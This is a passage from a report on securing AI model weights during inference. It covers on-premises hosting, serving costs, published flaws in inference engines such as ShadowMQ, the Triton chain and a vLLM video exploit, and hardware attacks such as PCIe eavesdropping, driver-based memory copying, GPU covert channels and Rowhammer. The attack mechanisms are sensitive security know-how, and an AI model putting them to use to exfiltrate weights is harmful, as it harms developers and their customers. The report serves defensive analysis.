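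In December 2026, AWS began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres through a product called AI Factories. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines. Interested organisations include Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. In Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), an Akbank executive explains that local rules require Turkish banks to keep their systems and data within the country. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

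Unlike at a site where the customer runs everything, the customer here controls the building, but AWS controls the machines and the inference engine. Prompts and answers stay on the site, while management and software updates pass through an outside AWS Region, according to HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026). The weights therefore need protection from people with physical access to the building and from anyone who can misuse the update system.

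On-site hosting also reduces the efficiency gained from large batches. AWS reserves each AI Factory for one customer or a group that the customer chooses. If one bank has 100 simultaneous users, its replica of the example model produces about 3,850 tokens per second, but the same machine could produce 14,000 in a busy public service.

### Who runs the leading models in late 2026

The table shows which company runs the machines behind each way of buying a model, as far as public statements allow.

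| Developer | Route to the model | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own services | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| OpenAI | AWS AI Factories | AWS, in the customer's building |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own services, including Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, with hardware from several suppliers |
| Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
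| Anthropic | Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Google and Microsoft sell access, but the operator is unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | AWS AI Factories | AWS, in the customer's building |
| Google | Google's own services and cloud | Google |
| Google | Gemini on customers' premises | The customer or a contractor |

These routes carry current models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model became generally available there on 8 September 2026 and runs on AWS's inference engine. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in December that customers could use Astra and its other frontier models on Bedrock. unwire.hk's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Sam Altman 現身 AWS 與 OpenAI 擴大 AI 合作* (2026) reports that at least one Bedrock customer was using the newer GPT-6.2 by then. Older models stay in service too. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives September 2027 as the model's earliest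 retirement date, so AWS will have to protect the weights for at least a year.

The companies' promises about access mostly concern customers' data. Amazon says that model providers cannot see customers' content, and that its Nitro v7 hardware gives operators no access to the Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs in an AI Factory. A barrier that keeps AWS staff from reading prompts in an accelerator's memory should also keep them from reading the weights there. Amazon also says that it meets Anthropic's security requirements, but does not specify them in its announcement. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments.

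### What security costs a large service

The expensive security measures slow down every token or restrict where, when and on which hardware a model can run. Hardware isolation, for example, slows some workloads. Lower throughput is especially costly while chips are scarce. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving. If a security measure cut output by 10%, replacing the lost capacity would cost roughly $260 million. If Anthropic could not get more machines, it might lose up to $1.6 billion in sales, although it could instead take machines from research.

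Machines dedicated to serving can't be used for other work when demand falls. DeepSeek reassigned some of its serving machines to research and training at night. Reserving enough machines all day to meet peak demand would have taken 278, which is 23% more than the average of 226.75 it used. At DeepSeek's assumed rent, the extra machines would have cost about $19,700 a day.

Standardising on one type of chip can raise costs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.082 on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system and $0.59 on the older H100, at the same speed per user. A developer whose security design works only on the older chip would pay about seven times as much. If the design required the newest chip, the developer would have to leave older machines idle during a shortage. Mixing chip types also creates a security problem, because, as Jain and colleagues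 point out, a single accelerator without isolation breaks a protected chain.

A developer that serves its models from fewer sites reaches fewer customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If Anthropic refused to let clouds run its models, it could serve some of those customers itself, but it would lose those who need the cloud's own service or local hosting. It would also still have to find machines to serve the customers it kept.

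Slower engine updates can leave a model running slowly for longer after its release. Engineers made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. That is an extreme case, because the software had worked poorly at launch. Still, a month-long security review of every engine update would have kept AMD users on very slow versions. Such reviews would also delay fixes for security flaws.

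Many other measures barely reduce throughput because they act only once per load or once per administrative action. If decrypting the weights adds a minute to the start of a machine that then runs for a day, it takes up 0.07% of the day. Deleting old caches, disabling crash dumps and requiring two people to approve each key release also have little effect, as does removing remote logins, although that makes faults harder to diagnose. These measures do not protect against everything, but a shortage of chips is no reason to postpone them.

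### How scale can improve security

More copies of the weights do not always mean a higher risk of theft, because a larger operator can spread the cost of security over more machines. A security team that costs $50 million a year adds $40,000 to the annual cost of each machine in a fleet of 1,250, but only about $1,500 in a fleet of 34,000. A large operator can also design its own hardware and use the same configuration everywhere. AWS, for example, promises to run AI Factories to the same security standards as its Regions.

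Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of copying the weights from any particular machine, independently of the others. With 1,250 machines, the chance of at least one theft is about 12%. If better machines cut the risk per machine to a tenth, the chance falls to 1.2%, which is lower than the 3.3% for a fleet of 340 ordinary machines. A large, well-defended fleet can therefore be safer than a smaller one with weaker defenses.

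This calculation suits attacks that target one machine at a time, such as tampering by a technician. It underestimates the danger of shared flaws, because an attacker who finds one in a standard engine can use it on every machine that runs that engine. An attacker who controls the key service or the update system may not need to break into individual machines. For these attacks, the number of separate operators matters more than the number of replicas. Placing ten machines with a new operator adds another group of administrators and another update system, which adding 100 machines to an existing fleet does not.

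## What have flaws in inference software exposed?

Since 2024, security researchers have found several flaws that could let an outsider run their own code in popular inference engines, and that code could read the weights. The researchers describe model theft as a possible result, but none reports that it happened. Other flaws in the same engines corrupt answers or stall the service without giving access to the weights.

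### How an engine handles strangers' requests

The engine first parses the bytes of a request into text, settings and sometimes images or video. When it groups requests into batches, it may save work by reusing the KV cache of an earlier request that began with the same text. The front end then sends instructions to the workers, which also exchange messages with one another.

An image decoder that mishandles a malformed file may write outside its allocated memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to run code. A caching error can mix up users' data, and a worker that accepts every message without checking it may run an attacker's commands.

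The worst outcome is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. An attacker who can do this in a worker process can get the weights. The worker needs permission to read its part of the accelerator's memory, and the operating system grants permissions to the whole process, so injected code has the same access as the engine's own code. It can call the functions the engine uses to move weights out of HBM. On the AMD machine, each worker could copy its 125 GB shard to host memory in about two seconds at the link's peak speed.

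Many engines run the front end as a separate process that holds no weights. Code running there has less access at first, but it can send messages to the workers. The separation therefore protects the weights only if the workers handle those messages safely.

### ShadowMQ and messages between workers

To send an object to another program, software converts it into a string of bytes. The receiver then rebuilds the object, which is called deserialisation. Python, the main language of AI software, has a standard tool for both steps, called pickle. The CERT Coordination Center, a US-sponsored body that publishes warnings about software flaws, explains that a pickle file contains data and instructions for rebuilding the object. The receiver executes those instructions, so anyone who can send it a pickle file may be able to run code on its machine.

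Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle messages over a network without checking who had sent them. Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

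An attacker needed network access to the engine's internal connections but no password. Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, and it lists theft of model data as a possible next step. It also found thousands of such connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. Many other programs use the same messaging library, so the count doesn't measure how many vulnerable engines were exposed.

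The flaw in vLLM applied to fewer systems than Oligo's account suggests. According to the maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), it affects only an older version of the engine, and only when that version splits a model across several hosts. The maintainers decided not to repair the old engine and told its remaining users to keep their machines on a secure network, but Oligo lists the flaw as fixed because a newer engine replaced the old one.

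The same advisory warns that an attacker who controls the primary host could use the flaw to take over the others. This weakens the protection gained by splitting a model across machines. If a 3 TB model runs on three machines, a thief who breaks into the primary one might collect all three shards instead of one.

SGLang had more flaws of this type in 2026. In March, the CERT Coordination Center reported one in SGLang's module for generating images and other media, and another in a feature that runs part of the model separately. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In July, the center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a third, which had no patch at the time. To exploit any of the three, an attacker needed network access to an internal port, and the operator had to have enabled the affected feature. The July flaw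 is the most relevant to large services, because expert parallelism spreads a mixture-of-experts model over many accelerators.

### The Triton chain

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server can run models built with many software frameworks. For Python models, the server passes requests to a separate process that loads and runs the model. The server and this process exchange data through shared memory, which both can read and change.

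*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes how an attacker could combine several flaws to cross this boundary. An error message revealed an internal name, and a feature for passing data efficiently failed to check which memory a client was allowed to use. A remote client without a password could then read and alter the private messages between the two processes. Wiz says this could lead to complete control of the server, but withheld the details of the last step. It lists model theft among the possible results but doesn't report having copied a model.

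The Hacker News (2025) gives severity scores of 8.1 and 7.5 out of 10 for two of the flaws. Such scores cover each flaw separately, so they can understate the danger of flaws used together. Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, 81 days later.

Triton ran the model in its own process, but the shared memory let an attacker interfere with it. Separating processes is much less useful if one process can write freely to memory the other relies on.

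### A flaw in video processing

The attacks on internal ports fail if a firewall blocks outsiders from those ports, but a vLLM flaw published in February 2026 could be exploited through the public interface. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, titled with the flaw's number in a public catalogue, rates it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. A client could send a link to a malicious video, which the server would download and decode. A bug in the video library could then corrupt the program's memory and let the attacker run commands on the host.

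A second bug made the attack more reliable. Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses so that attackers can't easily locate them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an error message from vLLM leaked enough about these addresses to cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

The attack required a model that accepts video. vLLM requires no password by default, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) warns that the attack was possible even on servers that required an API key. vLLM's guide for operators, *Security*, explains that the key protects only some of the server's functions. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), dated the day after publication, lists no exploitation.

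Some flaws expose memory without letting an attacker run any code. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes one in Ollama, a program for running language models locally. A remote attacker without a password could read the program's memory, including keys, prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama mostly runs published models, whose weights an attacker has little reason to steal, but a similar flaw could leak secret weights from an engine that kept them in host memory.

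### GRIEF and overlapping requests

Some errors appear only when several valid requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built to find them. A fuzzer is a program that generates many varied inputs and watches for failures. GRIEF simulates an attacker who is an ordinary customer. It generates groups of requests, varying their timing, which ones share text and which ones the client cancels. It then repeats suspicious runs under controlled conditions to rule out normal variation in the model's answers.

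The team, led from the University of Maryland, ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model. The paper's first version, in May, reported 15 vulnerabilities. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university, put the count at 16 by July. Developers had confirmed 10 of the vulnerabilities, and four had CVE numbers.

Seven of the confirmed flaws reported in the May paper affected the separation between requests. In one test, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15. It answered 87 in all ten runs when the request ran alone, but when an interfering request ran at the same time, it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

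Another flaw let one client stall other clients' requests. Before the interference, 3,618 requests from other clients finished, with a median wait of 12 milliseconds for the first token. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 requests received a first token. The service recovered once the interference stopped. In a separate test, a mix of valid requests crashed SGLang within about ten seconds.

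It is less clear whether users' prompts leaked. Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. But in the May study, when Zhao and colleagues changed the text of the interfering request, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. They concluded that this flaw did not behave like direct text leakage. Brachfeld may be describing a different flaw or a later result.

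None of these findings amounts to weight theft. A customer who corrupts another customer's answer still can't read the weights, although a crash dump could expose them. The researchers tested only servers they controlled, so they did not show that any hosted service had the same flaws.

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Access needed | What an attacker could reach | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
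| ShadowMQ | Internal network connections, without a password | Code execution in the engine | Reachable; no theft reported |
| SGLang flaws of 2026 | An internal port, with an optional feature enabled | Code execution on the host | Reachable; no theft reported |
| Triton chain | Remote requests, without a password | Private messages, potentially the whole server | Potentially reachable; no theft reported |
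| vLLM video flaw | Requests to a model that accepts video | Commands on the host | Reachable; no theft reported |
| Ollama memory leak | Remote requests, without a password | Keys, prompts and conversations in memory | Not named among the exposed data |
| GRIEF findings | An ordinary customer's access | Other users' answers and service, possibly prompts | No route to them reported |

### How far this applies to closed developers

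Most of the evidence comes from open-source engines, while many closed models run on private ones. Both kinds of engine must decode files, share caches and coordinate workers, so similar mistakes are likely. They may also share components. The vLLM video flaw depended on a bug in an outside library, which could affect any engine that used it in a similar way. Oligo, citing SGLang's own page, lists xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among SGLang's adopters, though the list doesn't show which models they run with it.

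Closed developers can still be much harder to attack. A developer that puts its engine behind a gateway and keeps its workers on a private network keeps strangers from exploiting flaws like ShadowMQ. Attackers also can't download its engine to practise on, although fewer outside researchers can look for its flaws. Several other vLLM flaws, such as NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, can be exploited only if the operator loads a malicious model. A developer that loads only its own weights avoids that risk, but a cloud that hosts models from many sources may not.

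Private networks can fail too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM service for transferring KV caches that listened on every network interface because of a PyTorch default, even though operators could configure it to use a private address. Insiders and attackers who have already taken over one machine can also exploit internal flaws. vLLM's guide warns that all traffic between the machines running it is insecure by default.

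Attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). The flaw put access keys at risk rather than weights.

The open-source record is therefore better evidence of what kinds of flaws closed engines may have than of how many. The video flaw is the most worrying precedent, because hiding internal ports doesn't stop an attack through a file that customers are allowed to send.

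### Measures that remove whole classes of flaw

Replacing pickle with a format that carries only data, such as JSON or msgpack, removes the cause of ShadowMQ. The receiver may still have bugs, but it no longer executes instructions from the message. Meta and Modular made this change. NVIDIA instead required each message to carry proof that its sender knows a secret key. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but someone who takes over a machine that has it can still send malicious messages. SGLang's developers had begun to move to msgpack by July 2026, but pickle was still the default.

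Memory-safe programming languages have checks that prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes outside its own block of memory, but programmers can bypass these checks. Ollama's flaw occurred in code that used a package to do so.

Operators can also keep complicated parsing away from the weights. Separate machines could decode images and video, turn text into tokens and send the workers only arrays of numbers in a fixed format. Someone who took over a decoder would then get users' data but still need another flaw to reach the weights. The interface can be simple, since a prompt of 32,000 tokens takes up 128 KB at four bytes per token and the worker can check that every number stands for a real token. The flaws in Triton suggest that the sender should have no access to the worker's memory.

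Turning off unnecessary functions keeps attackers from exploiting any flaws in them. vLLM's guide describes one developer function, which can run arbitrary operations on the engine, as "extremely dangerous". The guide recommends a gateway that forwards requests only for functions on an approved list.

Giving each customer a separate engine would stop customers from corrupting or stalling one another's requests. But each engine would process smaller batches, so the provider would need more replicas. Each replica holds a copy of the weights, so adding more could make the model easier to steal.

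## Which drivers, firmware and hardware have to be trusted?

Even if the inference engine has no flaws, the operating system, the accelerator's driver and firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), and the links between chips can all expose the weights. Together with the engine, they form the trusted base, which is everything that can expose the weights if it fails or an attacker controls it.

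Failures in drivers, firmware and hardware do different kinds of damage. A secrecy failure lets someone read data, an integrity failure lets someone change data or code, and an isolation failure lets one program observe or affect another across a barrier. An isolation failure may or may not reveal weights.

### The layers below the engine

The table describes an ordinary server without hardware isolation.

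| Layer | What it can reach | Who writes and updates it | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container runtime | The files and devices of each container; often the whole host | Open-source projects and the chip maker; the operator installs it | Mostly, because much of the source code is public |
| Host kernel | All host memory, including weights during loading | Linux developers; the operator installs it | Yes, but operators may run modified versions |
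| Accelerator driver | All HBM | Chip maker; whoever runs the operating system installs it | Partly, because NVIDIA publishes some of the source code |
| Hypervisor | The memory of every virtual machine on the host | Cloud provider or an open-source project | Rarely, if the cloud provider wrote its own |
| Accelerator firmware | All HBM, and any keys inside the accelerator | Chip maker | Rarely |
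| Remote-management controller | Start-up settings and firmware, and through them the software that loads the weights | Firmware company and server maker; the operator installs it | Sometimes, because open versions exist |
| Network card | Any host memory or HBM open to direct transfers | Card maker | Rarely |
| PCIe link and its switches | Everything that passes between host and accelerator | Chip and server makers | The traffic, with special equipment |
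| Links between accelerators | Intermediate results, and any HBM that the link may access | Chip maker | Rarely |

The driver and the accelerator's firmware have the most direct access to the weights, because they manage HBM. The host kernel, the core of the operating system, loads the driver, so whoever controls the kernel can replace the driver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that software alone cannot isolate a program from the kernel it runs on, because an attacker could load another kernel component that bypasses the protection.

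Network cards and accelerators can read and write host memory without going through the main processor. A hardware filter called the IOMMU limits which memory each device can reach, but the kernel or hypervisor sets the filter's rules. Public source code makes a software layer easier to check, but a developer that rents machines still can't see which version the cloud provider runs.

### Containers, drivers and management controllers

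A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits what the program can see of the machine. The separation is fairly weak because all containers on a host share one kernel. They also share one GPU driver, as Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) note in *PAGE404*, a study of leaks between GPU customers.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, and part of it runs with administrator rights while a container starts. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take over the host. The flaw broke isolation, and an attacker with administrator access to the host could then also break secrecy by reading weights and integrity by changing code.

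The attacker needed the operator to run a container the attacker had prepared. That is easy on a cloud that rents GPUs to anyone and runs customers' containers side by side. A developer that runs only its own containers is much safer, although an attacker might still tamper with a software package inside them.

Outside packages are a risk for the host's operating system as well. Jain and colleagues give the example of XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux in which someone hid a backdoor. Developers found the backdoor in 2024, before most production systems had installed the affected version, but it could have given an outsider access to many otherwise separate hosts.

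An attacker usually needs some access to the machine before they can exploit a driver flaw. NVIDIA regularly publishes bulletins about these flaws, the more serious of which let an ordinary account run code with the driver's privileges. The risk to weights is greatest after another failure, such as an attacker taking over a web server or monitoring program on the host. The attacker can then use a driver flaw to reach HBM, which the program itself had no permission to read.

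The remote-management controller, which lets staff restart a server from a distance, works even when the main processor is off. In 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that let an attacker bypass the login in MegaRAC, management firmware that several server makers use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later listed the flaw as exploited.

A controller normally cannot read HBM directly, but an attacker who controls it can restart the server with altered software that requests the weights as usual. A key service that checks only the machine's identity will release the key to the weights. The service can refuse if it requires signed evidence of the software that the machine started with.

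### Hermes and the PCIe link

Some attacks don't involve the serving software. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the architecture and weights of neural networks from the traffic on the PCIe link between host and GPU. That traffic mixes weights with commands and other data in a format NVIDIA does not document, so the team first worked out how to interpret it, then selected the relevant packets and put them in order.

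The preprint *Hermes Attack* (2020) reports the successful theft of neural networks on three NVIDIA GPU platforms. The stolen networks were exactly as accurate as the originals on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Secrecy failed completely even though the attacker only eavesdropped.

The attacker needed physical access to the machine and equipment to record traffic on the link. *Hermes Attack* (2020), the summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, describes a customer who might have both. The customer licenses a face-recognition model from another company for perhaps a million dollars a year, runs it on its own machines, and would save the fee by stealing it. A developer that lets customers host its model on their premises faces the same problem today.

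The same principle applies to large language models, because their weights also cross the link in readable form on an unprotected machine. Recording them would be harder, since the attacker would have to tap eight fast links while the 1 TB example model loads and capture 125 GB from each without disturbing the signals. Reconstructing the model might not be much harder, because its many layers are nearly identical in structure and the attacker may already know the architecture.

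No published study of Hermes has shown this. Jain and colleagues tested their own defence against the attack, but they had no recording hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and simulated the traffic. The model they recovered was a small image classifier.

Encrypting the PCIe link stops the Hermes attack as published. *DeepSteal* (2021), a paper on another way to extract weights, makes this point and adds that most earlier hardware attacks recovered a network's architecture rather than its weights. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts PCIe traffic, so Hermes mainly threatens machines that run without it. According to Jain and colleagues, most machines used for inference run without this mode.

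### What TunneLs did and did not show

Jain and colleagues describe another attack, TunnelS, in which a host that takes no part in serving reads a GPU's memory through a modified driver, using PCIe capacity that inference leaves idle. They cite *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), but that paper's main attack sends a slow signal between customers who share a GPU.

In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues added a function to NVIDIA's official driver that copied any part of the GPU's memory to a file on the host. They did this to learn how GPUs keep track of memory addresses. It worked because the driver can command the GPU's copying hardware, which can reach every address. The researchers controlled the host, and they did not use the tool to take memory from someone else's machine or to steal a model.

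In tests on NVIDIA L40S cards, Jain and colleagues used this method to copy 48 GB in about 45 seconds. To put the pieces of the model in the right order, they grouped neighbouring blocks of memory and tried different arrangements until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model, or 16 of its layers. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had at least one correct input-output pair.

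At the same speed, copying each accelerator's 125 GB share of the example model would take about two minutes, and an attacker could copy all eight shares at once. Reordering the pieces might take much longer, because a larger model has more of them. However, an attacker who can replace the driver normally has administrator rights on the host, and can look up where each piece belongs or read the decrypted weights while they load.

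The tests are therefore good evidence that a malicious driver can copy weights quickly during normal service, but weak evidence that an unrelated host can, because that host would need some further flaw to get access to the GPU.

### Sharing one accelerator

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into partitions with their own processors and memory, so a cloud provider can rent them to different customers. Zhang and colleagues found that the partitions still shared a small cache of recently used memory addresses. A program in one partition could fill the cache to slow down memory reads in another, where a cooperating program could interpret the delays as ones and zeros.

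In a test on GPUs rented from a commercial cloud, this covert channel carried 8 KB of random bits at about 31,000 bits per second with 99.8% accuracy. The attacker had to plant the sending program inside the victim's software, for example by tampering with a machine-learning library.

At that speed, the 1 TB example model would take about eight years to copy. A 256-bit decryption key would take about 14 milliseconds at 18,000 bits per second, a rate Zhang and colleagues reached without any errors. A slow leak between partitions can thus expose an entire model if the planted program can read the key and the attacker already has the encrypted file.

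Other leaks don't require cooperating code in the victim's software. Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied the GH200, which combines an NVIDIA GPU with a main processor. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All partitions share these counters and the driver that moves the data, so one customer's work delays another's.

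An attacker without administrator rights could time the delays to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with about 90% accuracy, and estimate how many tokens it had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. This breaks isolation and reveals something about users, but not the model's weights.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because it was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a leak in how MIG divides the cache for ordinary data. This leak is more awkward for NVIDIA because its documents present MIG as a foundation of its confidential computing.

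The links between GPUs can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) reports that timing differences on NVLink can carry information between programs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes both NVLink and PCIe as under-protected, particularly in AI data centres.

LeftoverLocals, an attack published in 2024, read data that another program had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast store inside the processor. Some chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear this memory before the next program ran. The researchers used the leftover data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. Local memory can also hold fragments of weights during a multiplication, but these would be very small parts of a large model.

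All these attackers must run a program on the same accelerator as the victim, or on one connected to it. That is realistic for small models on rented partitions, but much less so for the largest models, which Jain and colleagues say typically have whole machines to themselves. The example model needs all eight accelerators, so its operator has no partitions to rent out. An operator can remove most of this risk without waiting for new hardware by giving each machine to a single customer.

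### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electrical charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to write to. For years, researchers studied this effect in the memory of ordinary processors.

In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUHammer, which The Hacker News (2026) calls the first practical Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs. It worked on cards with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. By changing bits in memory, the attack reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. It compromised the models' integrity but did not reveal their weights to the attacker.

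GPUBreach, published in 2026, also broke secrecy. According to CyberInsider (2026), it changes bits in the tables that determine which program may use which part of GPU memory, so the attacker's program can read and write other programs' memory, including any weights there. Google paid the researchers a reward for reporting the problem, and NVIDIA indicated that it might update its advice on Rowhammer.

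Large models may not be exposed to GPUBreach. The blog HackingPassion (2026) reports complete attacks on the RTX 3060 and the RTX A6000, which both use GDDR6 memory. Tests on cards with the related GDDR6X memory found no changed bits. The large accelerators discussed so far use HBM, and results for GDDR6 may not apply to it. But HBM is also a form of DRAM, so the attack may still be possible in principle.

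Error-correcting memory is one defence against Rowhammer, since it detects and repairs some changed bits. Keeping strangers' programs off the accelerator helps against both Rowhammer and the timing leaks.

### Why fixes take so long

An operator cannot replace a driver while the engine is using it. The operator has to stop sending requests to the machine, let the current ones finish, install the new driver, restart the engine and load the weights again. If a replica spans three machines, all three have to stop together. Some firmware updates also require staff to cut the server's power.

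If each update takes an hour and the operator can take 2% of a fleet of 1,250 machines offline at once, it can update 25 machines at a time and finish in 50 hours. Even with an update every month, each machine would be offline only about 0.14% of the time, so the lost capacity explains little of the delay.

Testing and coordination can take much longer. A new driver may slow the model down, change its answers slightly or crash with a particular version of the engine, so a careful operator first tries it on a few machines under real traffic. Firmware may pass from the chip maker to the server maker and then to the cloud provider, each of which tests it. A developer that uses several clouds and kinds of chip has to follow several update schedules. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, so the machines updated last are at the greatest risk.

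Some flaws have no simple software fix. Dividing the shared address cache would require a change to the chip, although Zhang and colleagues built a countermeasure for their covert channel. They told NVIDIA about the shared cache in October 2022, and by the time they published, they had heard only that the company had opened an internal ticket. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design*, a 2024 paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, one of whom worked at NVIDIA, still described the cache as shared, though it dealt mainly with performance.

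### GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Nearly all the published attacks described here target GPUs, mostly NVIDIA's, partly because researchers can easily get them. Zhang's team installed a card in its own server and changed the driver, while Nazaraliyev's team ran a modified driver on machines from CloudLab and Lambda Cloud. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are mainly available to rent, so fewer outsiders can open one or record the traffic on its links.

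The shorter list of known flaws in TPUs and Trainium is weak evidence that they are safer than GPUs. The 2024 survey finds that researchers still depend on reverse engineering to study GPUs, because chip makers disclose too little to evaluate them systematically. That problem is probably worse for chips that researchers cannot buy.

The number of companies involved clearly differs. On an NVIDIA machine in Amazon's cloud, a developer has to trust NVIDIA's driver and firmware as well as AWS's hypervisor and host hardware, whereas AWS is responsible for all of these on a Trainium machine. Google is in a similar position when it runs TPUs in its own data centres. A single company can fix a flaw across several layers without waiting for a supplier, but no independent chip maker checks its work. For instance, AWS's promise that its operators have no access to Trainium's memory depends largely on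 hardware that AWS designed.

### What the SL5 Task Force asks of chip makers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), starts from the assumption that an attacker may control the host. The accelerator must then protect the weights by itself, for which the draft lists several features:

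- The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may read, and a host administrator cannot override it.
- Weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts them. It must shut out the host before it starts.
- The accelerator encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.
- It has its own store for keys and a unique identity from the factory, which lets it prove to a remote key service which chip it is.
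- It accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer and records what it started with.
- It checks the signature of every program it runs, including the small ones that perform single operations.
- It detects or resists physical tampering wherever data are readable, including its memory and processing cores.

With these features, a modified driver could no longer copy the contents of HBM to the host, and a recorder on the PCIe link would capture only encrypted weights.

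Signed programs can still be dangerous in combination. Suppose one signed program copies data within HBM and another sends a block of memory to the host as the model's answer. A malicious host could use the first program to copy weights into that block and then run the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find no mechanism that prevents it in current products.

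They consider two remedies promising. The accelerator's firmware could check that programs run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these programs can't leak weights, alone or in combination. This second approach would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the inference engine harder to write.

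NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already support confidential computing but fall short of what the draft calls for in other ways. Their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment on the host's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the accelerator. Under the draft, the accelerator would control both. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, which the draft includes.

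A developer cannot add most of these features to chips it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware protections take years to develop and that customers have to influence a chip while its maker is still designing it. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

The draft also tells buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example by checking that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Such tests can find a missing or broken feature, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor hidden in the chip during manufacturing, which could bypass every other protection. The draft therefore asks chip makers to guard against tampering from design through production, but a developer still has to trust that they do.

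## What do fine-tuning and adapter services add to the exposure?

A plain inference service runs the same model for everyone. Many providers also offer fine-tuning, in which they train the model a little further on a customer's own examples. A bank might supply 5,000 customer questions with answers and get a private version that answers in the bank's style. The provider has to train, store and serve that version alongside other customers' versions. Each step brings customers' material close to the base weights, the original weights that every version starts from.

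### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so each customer's version of the 1 TB example model is another complete 1 TB file. Serving a hundred versions at once takes at least a hundred replicas. A thief needs to steal only one version, because a slightly retrained copy is about as useful as the original.

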